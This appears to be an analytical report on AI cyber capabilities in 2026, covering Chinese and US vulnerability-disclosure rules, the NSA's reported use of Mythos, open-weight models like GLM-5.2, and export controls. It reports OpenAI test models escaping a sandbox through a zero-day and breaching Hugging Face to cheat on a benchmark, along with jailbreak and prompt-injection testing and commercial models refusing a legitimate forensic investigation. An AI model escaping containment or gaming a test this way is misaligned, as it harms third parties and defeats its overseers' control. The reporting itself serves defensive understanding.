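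Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told reporters that Tulongfeng might not be as good as Mythos but showed that "these things are going to come out anyway", according to The News International. By September, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, which supports his point. His point also undermines the nuclear comparison, because states have kept nuclear weapons rare for 80 years by controlling materials that are hard to make, and nothing similar limits the copying of software.

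A simpler explanation is that Zhou had something to sell. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, noted that he said China needs its own offensive and defensive system and then pitched his company's. He told his audience that the industry's old remedies might no longer work, and 360's press text predicted a period of frequent attacks on China's critical infrastructure. Both claims help a company that has just launched new remedies. That doesn't make them wrong, and Anthropic also benefits when people believe its model is extraordinarily powerful. But Zhou's commercial interest is a reason to judge his argument on its merits and not treat it as inside information about Chinese strategy.

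### What Chinese officials have said

Zhou's seat on China's top political advisory body gives him a platform, but the body does not make law or command the armed forces. The military's own ideas about deterrence predate Mythos. The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter for senior officers, covers strategic deterrence and how modern technology affects it. Zhou's interest in new kinds of deterrent is therefore not unusual in China, but that does not show that the government has adopted his plan.

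China's official position on nuclear weapons themselves is very different from Zhou's. On November 19, at a summit with the American and Russian leaders in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for nuclear weapons to be completely banned and destroyed, according to United Daily News' *北京出大招！習近平喊話美俄*. China keeps such weapons, so its leaders presumably see some use in them, but Xi did not present them as a model for keeping the peace.

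The most direct official statement about Mythos came in an article by Chen Yixin, who runs China's main intelligence service as minister of state security. It appeared on September 13 in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, according to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). The second of six AI risks Chen listed was a "disruptive upgrade" of cyber attack and defence. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malicious software, and easier to turn both into weapons.

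Chen agreed with Zhou about the danger. According to Martin, Chen wrote that some countries and organisations can now quickly find large numbers of flaws and connect them into complete attacks, and that this seriously threatens China's critical infrastructure. But he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin reports no call from him for an equal weapon. Chen's first concern was political. He warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply.

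He also criticised foreign export controls and closed AI systems, and described AI as an international public good. A day later, the Cyberspace Administration published a new version of its AI guidance, which identifies loss of control as a core risk. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns. The possibility of AI acting without oversight is another difference from nuclear weapons, whose targets are chosen by people.

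In its annual review in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called Chinese cyber activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the country faces, according to Global Times, which cited British newspapers. The centre also forecast that by 2028 AI would probably enable a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, in which hackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Omni's *Peking slår tillbaka mot brittisk cybervarning*, a Swedish summary of AFP's reporting, adds that the centre expects both China and Russia to use AI regularly in cyber operations within two years to pursue geopolitical goals.

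Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied on November 4, according to Global Times, that Britain was smearing China with speculation and no evidence, and was using cyberattacks as an old excuse to hold back Chinese AI. She called the cyber risks of AI a problem for all countries and asked for new international rules under the United Nations. A commentary in China-US Focus had similarly argued that Mythos makes multilateral cooperation more important.

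Xiao Xinguang, the chief software architect at Antiy, another security company, made the argument for a deterrent. He told Global Times that Western countries want to keep their ability to launch AI attacks while denying their targets "the right to build their own deterrent". He has a point about double standards. Britain has officially described its own offensive cyber programme as serving "both deterrence and operational purposes", as quoted in IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*. But Britain has become less sure about deterrence in cyberspace. Its 2016 cyber strategy asserted that the principles of deterrence apply there as they do in the physical world, and the Carnegie Endowment (2021) found the next strategy more cautious.

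The Chinese government would face a further difficulty in following Zhou's advice, because it routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations. Leaked documents suggest otherwise, and Martin says they appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. China may therefore already have a considerable ability to retaliate, but it would have to be more open about it to get much deterrence.

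## Who learns of the flaws that these systems find

A government that learns of a software flaw early has more time to use it for spying or attacks before the maker repairs it and users install the repair. Chinese rules give the state early notice of many flaws, although the duty to report them is narrower than the press usually suggests. The United States has no such general duty, but its agencies look for flaws themselves and may keep some secret.

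### The two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry jointly issued rules on managing vulnerabilities in July 2021. According to the Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal, Chinese law forces researchers to disclose any flaw they find to security agencies. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) give the deadline as 48 hours. They say the duty seems to extend to flaws in other companies' code.

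The industry ministry describes a narrower duty. About a week after the rules were released, its cybersecurity bureau explained in *防范网络安全重大风险 保障国家网络安全* (2021) that "network product providers" must send the ministry information about a flaw within two days. These are roughly the companies that make or supply the affected hardware or software. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also lists the deadline for providers only. The rules merely encourage other people who find a flaw to tell the provider and the official databases.

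In the hotel example, the lock maker has two days to tell the ministry that its locks open after a power cut, but a guest who notices the problem has no deadline.

A flaw found by someone other than the provider may still reach the ministry quickly. Under the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), a provider's duties begin when it discovers a flaw or is told of one. So if 360's Tulongfeng finds a flaw in Windows, the text does not oblige 360 to tell the ministry. But if the rules apply to Microsoft, it has two days to tell the ministry once 360 informs it of the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso think the rules apply to any company doing business in China, and they found a handful of foreign firms on a list of companies that submit flaws in their own industrial products.

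A provider that refuses to correct a breach can face a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $70,000. That is a trivial sum for Microsoft, but a large foreign company may well care more about its relations with Chinese regulators.

Not all lawyers describe the duty the same way. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide that treats the rules as still in force, puts the two-day deadline on network operators. The ministry helped write the rules, so its explanation is probably more reliable.

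### What happened to Alibaba Cloud

The ministry may expect more than the text requires. On November 24, 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a critical flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* reports that the ministry learned of the flaw from a third party on December 9. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud as a threat intelligence partner for six months.

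Cary and Del Rosso cite this case in support of their wider reading, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The South China Morning Post described the legal duty as covering flaws in a company's own software, and Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j. The reported penalty was the temporary loss of a partnership, not the fine set out in the rules. The ministry may simply have expected a partner in sharing intelligence to share what it knew. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how severe the flaw was and had not passed on the information in time.

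Alibaba Cloud almost certainly used Log4j in its own services, however, so it might have counted as the provider of an affected product. Whatever the legal basis, other Chinese companies had good reason to conclude that they should tell the ministry about flaws early.

The company 360 has long reported flaws to regulators, including some that Tulongfeng found, so the state evidently learns of many of 360's discoveries, whether or not the law requires the company to report them.

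### Publishing a flaw and telling foreigners

Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. According to Duan and Xie, someone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries. Anyone who publishes a flaw must publish a repair or precautions at the same time. The rules forbid exaggerating the danger and releasing tools made specifically for attacks. During major national events, publication needs the police ministry's approval.

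Some of this resembles normal practice elsewhere. Security researchers in many countries tell the software's maker first and give it time to prepare a fix, because early publication also helps attackers. The bigger difference is that the ministries have a role in deciding when a researcher may speak about a flaw.

The rule on sharing with foreigners is stricter. A researcher may not give unpublished information about a flaw to any organisation or person abroad except the product's provider. 360 may therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but it may not warn a German hospital that uses Windows or ask an American researcher to check the finding. It may not tell the US government either, though it can tell the Chinese ministry at once.

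### From the ministry to the intelligence services

SecurityWeek reports that Eugenio Benincasa, the ETH Zurich researcher who assessed 360's tool in April, thinks such arrangements may matter more than any technical comparison with Mythos. He told Bloomberg that closer ties between Chinese firms and the state mean better tools for finding flaws "can translate more directly into offensive use". If he is right, a tool somewhat weaker than Mythos could still be more useful to its government.

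Cary and Del Rosso traced how reports of software flaws could reach Chinese intelligence. The industry ministry must share its reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose technical partners can see reports. These partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, and a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

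The Ministry of State Security also receives flaws more directly, through a route that does not depend on the 2021 rules. It runs its own vulnerability database, and companies that want to be its official supporters have to supply flaws. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of supporting companies grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Adding up the requirements, Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical.

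That is a minimum derived from membership rules, so the real number could be much higher, and AI could raise it considerably. Tulongfeng's claimed total in June already exceeded the yearly minimum for all 151 companies combined, though most of its findings lacked outside confirmation.

Flaw reports can reach the intelligence services, but this does not prove that the services use them. The best evidence that they do dates from 2017, when the security company Recorded Future analysed publication dates in the State Security database. It concluded that the ministry had probably held back severe flaws while its hackers used them. The database's older monthly reports later disappeared from the website, and the remaining ones begin in the month Recorded Future published its findings. This evidence is fairly damning, but it predates the rules by four years.

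The evidence since then is less clear. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days, and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso cautioned that less than a year of data was too little to show a trend.

They also looked at a public CNCERT/CC database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. It published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. A delay while makers prepared repairs would explain some of the fall, but most of the flaws should eventually have appeared if the makers had learned of them and repaired them. One foreign company told the researchers that it was reporting flaws in its products to the Chinese ministry and getting no such reports in return. Reports from China had also fallen sharply. A single anonymous company is weak evidence, though its account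 is consistent with the drop in published flaws.

American policy probably also contributed to the fall in reports. According to Cary and Del Rosso, an earlier Atlantic Council study found that Chinese firms reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on its Entity List. The Chinese firm 360 is on that list.

The value of advance notice depends on how long repairs take. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between a report and a repair in 2018 and 2019. If a maker tells the ministry on the second day, the state has about a week before the repair comes out, plus however long users take to install it. AI may lengthen that period considerably, because it finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

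### The Chinese defence

The industry ministry says the rules protect users and make repairs more reliable. In its explanation, it argued that news of a flaw can spread quickly through online platforms, the media and conferences, and harm many people before a repair exists. It also complained that some private platforms for collecting flaws were badly run and published flaws without permission. The rules require makers to keep a channel open for reports, repair flaws promptly and tell affected users what to do. These requirements are sensible, and many companies outside China would benefit from them.

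Collecting flaw reports centrally can also help defenders. Cary and Del Rosso, who are otherwise very critical, think the ministry's database probably makes attacks easier to detect. If security companies can see a report before a fix exists, they can update their products to recognise attempts to use the flaw. The two researchers could not confirm that the companies have this access.

The ministry's explanation does not address the main criticism, that intelligence officers may also see the flaws. The state could protect users by collecting flaws and still exploit some of them before they are fixed.

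360 also replies that it tells the software's makers about the flaws. CBINEWS reported that Zhou Hongyi cited three Microsoft flaws at the launch. Microsoft can hardly recognise a flaw that nobody has reported to it, so these imply that 360 handed over the details, although 360's claim to one of them is doubtful. 360 has also pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to confirm flaws in their products, which a company that wanted to keep every discovery for the Chinese state would not do.

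360 could have told the Chinese authorities before it told Microsoft. The launch reports don't include the dates, which would settle much of the matter. If 360 told both on the same day, critics could object to little beyond the state's ordinary head start, but a gap of several months would be alarming. Zhou gave one reason for suspicion in 2017, when he called vulnerabilities "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China", as quoted by Cary and Del Rosso. That year, China barred its security experts from foreign hacking contests, where they had been revealing flaws to the makers in return for prizes.

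### How the United States decides what to keep

An American researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker for money, report it for free, or tell nobody. Cary and Del Rosso note that the government cannot compel a report. Once the maker or another authorised body assigns the flaw a public identification number, the flaw appears in a public government database.

The US government has a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for flaws that its own agencies find or acquire. The White House published its charter in November 2017. An agency with a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service. Representatives of the intelligence agencies and of departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and State then decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for government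 use.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the same flaw and how much damage it could do. It weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the harm to American companies and foreign relations if the secret comes out. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision at least once a year.

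The charter states that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but it allows exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners that limit what the government may disclose. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because the number of flaws the government keeps is secret. In 2017, attackers used a stolen NSA tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, which showed the risks of keeping flaws. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities.

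Both governments can therefore hold flaws that the makers don't know about. In China, private companies have to tell the state about flaws in their own products, while the American process covers only flaws that the government itself has obtained. This supports Benincasa's view that China has an advantage in collecting flaws, but it doesn't show that China uses more of them.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

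The Financial Times reported in early June that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The report came out shortly before Mythos 5 launched, so the model was presumably Mythos Preview. The engineers adapt the model and support its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. They may not take part in live operations.

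Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the stated rationale that America's adversaries will surely use such technology too. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is surprising because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had recently labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had tried to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

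Anthropic presented Mythos Preview in April as a tool for finding and repairing flaws, but within two months its staff were reportedly helping the NSA to attack with it. If the report is right, the contrast between Chinese firms that serve the state and American firms that only help defenders is too simple. There is still a difference, because the engineers are reportedly helping the NSA run the model itself, and the Financial Times account, as others relay it, does not describe Anthropic giving the agency flaws found by other customers.

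A new flaw that the NSA finds with Mythos should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, unless an exception applies. The process was designed for people from several departments to decide on flaws one at a time. If a model finds hundreds in a week, the reviewers may fall behind, as software maintainers have.

### The Shield of Bedrock and Project Glasswing

Zhou launched 360's alliance, the Shield of Bedrock (磐石之盾), together with Tulongfeng on June 24. He compared it with Project Glasswing, which he said America had used to protect its own critical infrastructure, and said China needed a security alliance too.

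雷峰网 lists ten initial members. UnionTech and Kylin make operating systems, Hygon, Phytium and Biren design chips, and Dameng makes databases. The others are the business software company Kingdee, the middleware company Baolande, China Mobile's cloud service and the security company Hillstone. Most of them supply products that China wants to use in place of foreign ones. Major companies of this kind and operators of critical infrastructure get priority access to 360's tools.

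Glasswing is much larger and more international. Its partners include makers of software used worldwide, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Chinese users benefit from many of the repairs, but few foreigners use Kylin or Dameng, so the Shield will probably do less for people outside China.

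The two-day rule may apply to members of both alliances. Shield members are mostly makers checking their own products, so they must tell the ministry what they find. Cary and Del Rosso read the duty as also covering foreign companies that do business in China. Apple and Microsoft would then have to tell the ministry within two days about flaws that Mythos finds in products they sell there. Some of its most valuable findings could therefore have to go to Beijing before the flaws are fixed, even though Washington kept Mythos itself away from China.

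### Hidden back doors

A government can also obtain a flaw by having a manufacturer put one in. Such a back door lets someone into the product but looks like ordinary code or an honest mistake. The United States restricts Chinese routers, drones and cars partly because it fears back doors.

Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy, thinks that models like Mythos weaken this argument. Her guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Does Mythos change cyber risk on Chinese hardware?*, starts from the fears that the Chinese government will make manufacturers build back doors into products, and that the manufacturers' superior knowledge of those products will let them add one later. Customers who can search a product with a powerful model may well find a back door before anyone uses it, and they can also learn much of what the manufacturer knows about the product's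 weaknesses.

A maker caught in this way would have to close the back door or explain why it would not. Eoyang argues that refusing would destroy customers' trust, and points out that the NSA's reputation still suffers from promoting a flawed encryption algorithm. She therefore wants buyers to examine products maker by maker, and thinks broad import bans based on national origin will raise costs without making anyone safer.

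ChinaTalk's editor, Jordan Schneider, cautioned that a 2027 model might create a back door that a 2026 model cannot find, especially if the customer keeps installing updates from the same Chinese company. He added that many of the bans also protect American industry, which matters in a war even if every imported drone is secure.

The first caveat is serious because a manufacturer can run the same models as its customers and keep rewriting a back door until none of them detects it. It could also disguise the back door as a common mistake. In Semgrep's August test, Mythos missed most of the flaws, even though they were accidents that nobody had tried to hide. Eoyang is probably right that back doors have become riskier to plant, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that a product has none.

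Eoyang's argument also implies that Chinese companies have a commercial reason to dislike the two-day rule. Once customers in India or Europe can find flaws themselves, they will want makers to repair them openly. A customer who reports a flaw to a Chinese router company would have good reason to wonder who else will know about it two days later. She thinks Chinese firms will lose trust and eventually sales because they must inform the government first.

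## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

Z.ai does not learn what people find when they run GLM-5.2 on their own computers. A German hospital can therefore search its software for flaws without revealing them to a Chinese company or, through it, a Chinese ministry, but criminals can also search for flaws without Z.ai knowing what they find.

A company that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to withdraw the model. In June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline under a US directive. This was possible because customers reached them through services that Anthropic controlled. If Z.ai stopped offering GLM-5.2, every downloaded copy would still work, and Z.ai could not make anyone install a version with better safeguards. An article on Kimi K3 in The Decoder quotes a warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk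 of misuse."

Attackers may also get more out of a model over time. In Booz Allen's tests, a good harness let a middling model rival Mythos. Somebody may build such a harness for GLM-5.2 next year, so tests from the summer of 2026 may understate what the model will eventually help people do.

360 offered Tulongfeng first to selected Chinese organisations, and it can refuse customers or cut them off. But small companies abroad get no help from the tool. And because 360 decides who can use it, controlled access does little to reassure anyone who fears the Chinese state more than criminals.

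Not everyone who can download an open model can run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, using a version that stores each parameter in eight bits and takes up roughly 750 gigabytes. The German site KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3, which is the same size as GLM-5.2, and calls the hardware requirement brutal. That is little more than two bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed copy, which may well perform worse. Someone with only a laptop cannot meet these requirements, but an organised criminal group can rent or steal the computing power.

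### Safeguards that users can remove

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would help attackers by giving it 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, covering activities such as sabotage and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known methods of getting past a model's safeguards and picked the most effective, but GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests. The method also usually made its answers less detailed, so an attacker would have gained little.

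The second test gave GLM-5.2 ten of ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks, and it refused none of them. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request is not openly malicious.

It would be hard to train a model to do much better without making it less useful to defenders. Security teams often build exploits to prove that flaws are real, and the technical work looks the same whoever asks for it. A company that hosts a model can look at other evidence, such as who the customer is and what else the account has been doing. When a model runs on a private computer, the only evidence available to it is the conversation.

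Both tests used the model as Z.ai published it. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, and calls its own results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusals in the first test may therefore stop careless or unskilled users, but would not stop a capable group for long.

### What attackers have done so far

Hackers took an interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that people in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted publicly known jailbreaking methods fairly well. The forum users may be boasting, or they may be asking for work that the model does not refuse.

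Roye Bass, who studies ransomware groups at the company Halcyon, said criminals can use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools for writing phishing emails and fraud scripts. They already buy illicit language models and stolen access to commercial ones from each other. Writing phishing emails and fraud scripts doesn't require the skill with exploits that GLM-5.2 lacked, so the model's poor scores on ExploitBench don't show that it would be less useful for fraud.

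Travis Lanham, chief technology officer of the security company Armadin, warned that GLM-5.2 could help attackers who have already broken into a network move through it creatively and combine exploits as an elite human attacker would. The test results are less alarming, because GLM-5.2 got stuck partway through long simulated attacks, but a skilled person could take over at that point.

The most serious real attack publicly known from that summer was on Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the Israeli company Dream found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation. The attackers had taken more than 2,500 personnel records, among other data. Their system of AI agents also scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. It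 corrected its own mistakes as it worked.

CyberScoop describes the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers, but SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* notes that neither Taiwan nor Dream had formally confirmed the attackers' identity or origin.

The case is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it first appears. CyberScoop says the hackers used open-source AI models, but the two products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are what it calls frameworks, software that organises agents. An open framework can run a closed model. Dream also says the attackers had to get around safeguards, which they could have avoided by removing the refusals from an open model. Neither account connects the attack to GLM-5.2.

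Dream added that building such a system takes much more than running a model, and that the attackers had carefully adjusted theirs to the task and worked on how the agents coordinated. Baker told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware researchers had seen in real use were not very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI to expand their operations as much as they wanted.

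Basic precautions can still stop an automated attack. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the recovered log of an agent that chose targets, assessed their flaws and launched exploits after a single instruction from a person. Ordinary good configuration of the target systems stopped it. But an agent that can easily try thousands of targets will eventually reach some badly run ones.

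### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-known defensive use of GLM-5.2 was in July at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. An AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agent it was.

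The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Investigators had to work out what it had reached, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. They first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models through the providers' own services. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

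The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers because the commercial models would not do the work. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which Hugging Face described as a second benefit. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that failed as Claude Opus and Fable. Fable 5 normally routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so Hugging Face's team may in effect have tried the same model twice. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that using the commercial models had also been slower and more expensive.

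Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, which relays that interview, overstates GLM-5.2's role in its headline. According to Hugging Face, a separate AI monitoring system alerted staff to the attack, and they closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. GLM-5.2 helped staff understand the attack, which Jernite said let them contain it very quickly.

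The attack came from models made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had been taking the exploit-building test ExploitGym in an environment without direct internet access. The models found and exploited a zero-day in another company's software to get online. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent had inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions and broke in to cheat.

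Keeping the weights private therefore did not stop OpenAI's models from doing harm. But once OpenAI learned what had happened, it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved and cut off its researchers' access to it. Z.ai could not do that with GLM-5.2 after a similar incident.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives the same advice. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, because much of its work is hosting them, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

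An attacker can hide instructions in a document or log, hoping that an AI reading it will obey them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against the best of 31 public versions of this attack, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new versions, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. These results made it a fairly sensible choice for reading an attacker's log.

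### Which side gains more

GLM-5.2's strengths suit defenders better than attackers. It was good at finding some kinds of flaw and at explaining what an attacker had done, but poor at building advanced exploits and at carrying out long attacks. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it, while a defender can usually repair it without a working exploit.

That advantage may not last, because GLM-5.3 is much better at building exploits and an attacker can hand more of the work to it.

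Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs were already the bottleneck. A cheap open model lets more people find flaws but does not give volunteer maintainers more time to fix them. Defenders have a clearer advantage with private code, such as a hospital's booking system, because they can search all of it while outsiders see only the public parts.

A fair comparison should also consider what each side would use without GLM-5.2. Criminals would still have other open models and stolen accounts. Defenders would have commercial models, which often help but may refuse when help is most urgent. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Hugging Face might have avoided the refusals by registering before the incident, but the investigators would still have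 had to send the attacker's data and stolen credentials to another company. Open weights are hardest to replace where secrecy matters or where a provider might cut off access.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on August 17 that open-weight models with cyber skills that match or nearly match the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page for GLM-5.3. He has a commercial interest in the matter, and his company's own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, though neither fact makes his forecast wrong. A month later, nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the rise in reported flaws.

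On this evidence, the release of GLM-5.2 probably helped defenders at least as much as attackers in its first few months. This judgment is tentative because victims often discover attacks late, and criminals have no reason to publish their successes, whereas Hugging Face described its own success in a blog post.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 more cautiously than GLM-5.2. When it announced the model on August 14, it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety testing and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. KIberblick reports that, according to the model card, the model's cyber abilities had developed faster than expected and improved most in the later stages of exploitation.

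eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. The delay was short, but other Chinese companies may find the precedent awkward to ignore.

It also gave defenders a small head start. Two weeks would have been enough to fix some flaws, but it was not enough for most users to install the fixes, or for maintainers to deal with the 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects that Z.ai listed at the launch. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It could have provided both the list and the scans without publishing the weights.

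The GLM-5.3 weights came out on August 28 under a new licence. ITHome reports that the licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outside customers. This may make the largest cloud companies more careful, but it doesn't stop criminals from misusing a private copy.

Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model after release. It argued that the world could not have "only open attack surfaces" and needed an "open shield" too. If the new safeguards were the main protection, two weeks spent improving them would mostly have made misuse harder for people who did not know how to remove them.

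### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of Kimi K3's successor. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept the material that teaches general programming.

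Filtering training data is, in principle, harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. Removing an ordinary model's refusals restores access to abilities it already had, but a model trained on filtered data may never have learned them. A determined group could try to teach it those abilities, but would need suitable training material and the hardware to train a model of about three trillion parameters.

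The filtering had a modest effect. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions, so it failed twice as often. The Next Web reports that the previous model scored 33 per cent, which means the filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement. This fits the view of Anthropic's researchers that hacking ability largely follows from general programming skill. A company probably could not remove much more of that ability without making its model worse at programming, which few customers would want.

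Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, the limit will rise whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking, so a model too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable next year. This has some logic, because defenders should by then have used the stronger models to fix many flaws. But ordinary criminals may not have access to those stronger models, in which case the open one would make them more capable.

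The company also argued that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering that makes a model worse at finding and exploiting flaws probably also makes it less useful for this work.

### Whether Beijing will limit open release

By early July, people were already debating whether the Chinese government would continue to allow open releases. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that as open models approached the risks of Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026).

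China has strong reasons not to ban open releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI. By publishing their weights, the companies gave up revenue but gained trust and users around the world. A ban would sacrifice much of that advantage while the American companies still had the stronger closed models.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would restrict the core technology of models trained on sensitive data that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage. Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. GLM-5.3 has only 753 billion parameters, but it might meet the ranking criterion.

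The proposal would restrict open release much less than those thresholds suggest. etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's explanation that open-source AI exports would get automatic licences, so companies could export essentially as soon as they had filed. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, and foreign customers could still use restricted models through Chinese companies' online services.

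An automatic licence gives officials a record of each release but little power to block it. Exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final, which ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list had required. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting information so that it can decide later what to license. Officials could therefore build on the system to impose real limits if an open Chinese model caused serious harm.

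Early experience suggests the government wanted releases to continue. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a state-media account that both companies had registered and completed the procedures for open release and use abroad by October 22. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* adds that MiniMax's registration covered some models it had not yet released.

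The ministries were stricter about tools made for hacking. They proposed banning exports of certain AI systems that generate malicious code, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and the armed forces. They also proposed requiring a licence for AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. 360 might therefore need permission to sell Tulongfeng to a foreign bank that could download GLM-5.3 for free. Regulating hacking tools more strictly makes less sense as general models get better at the same work. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on November 20, it was still unsettled which technologies were covered and which activities companies must register.

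## How the US government responded
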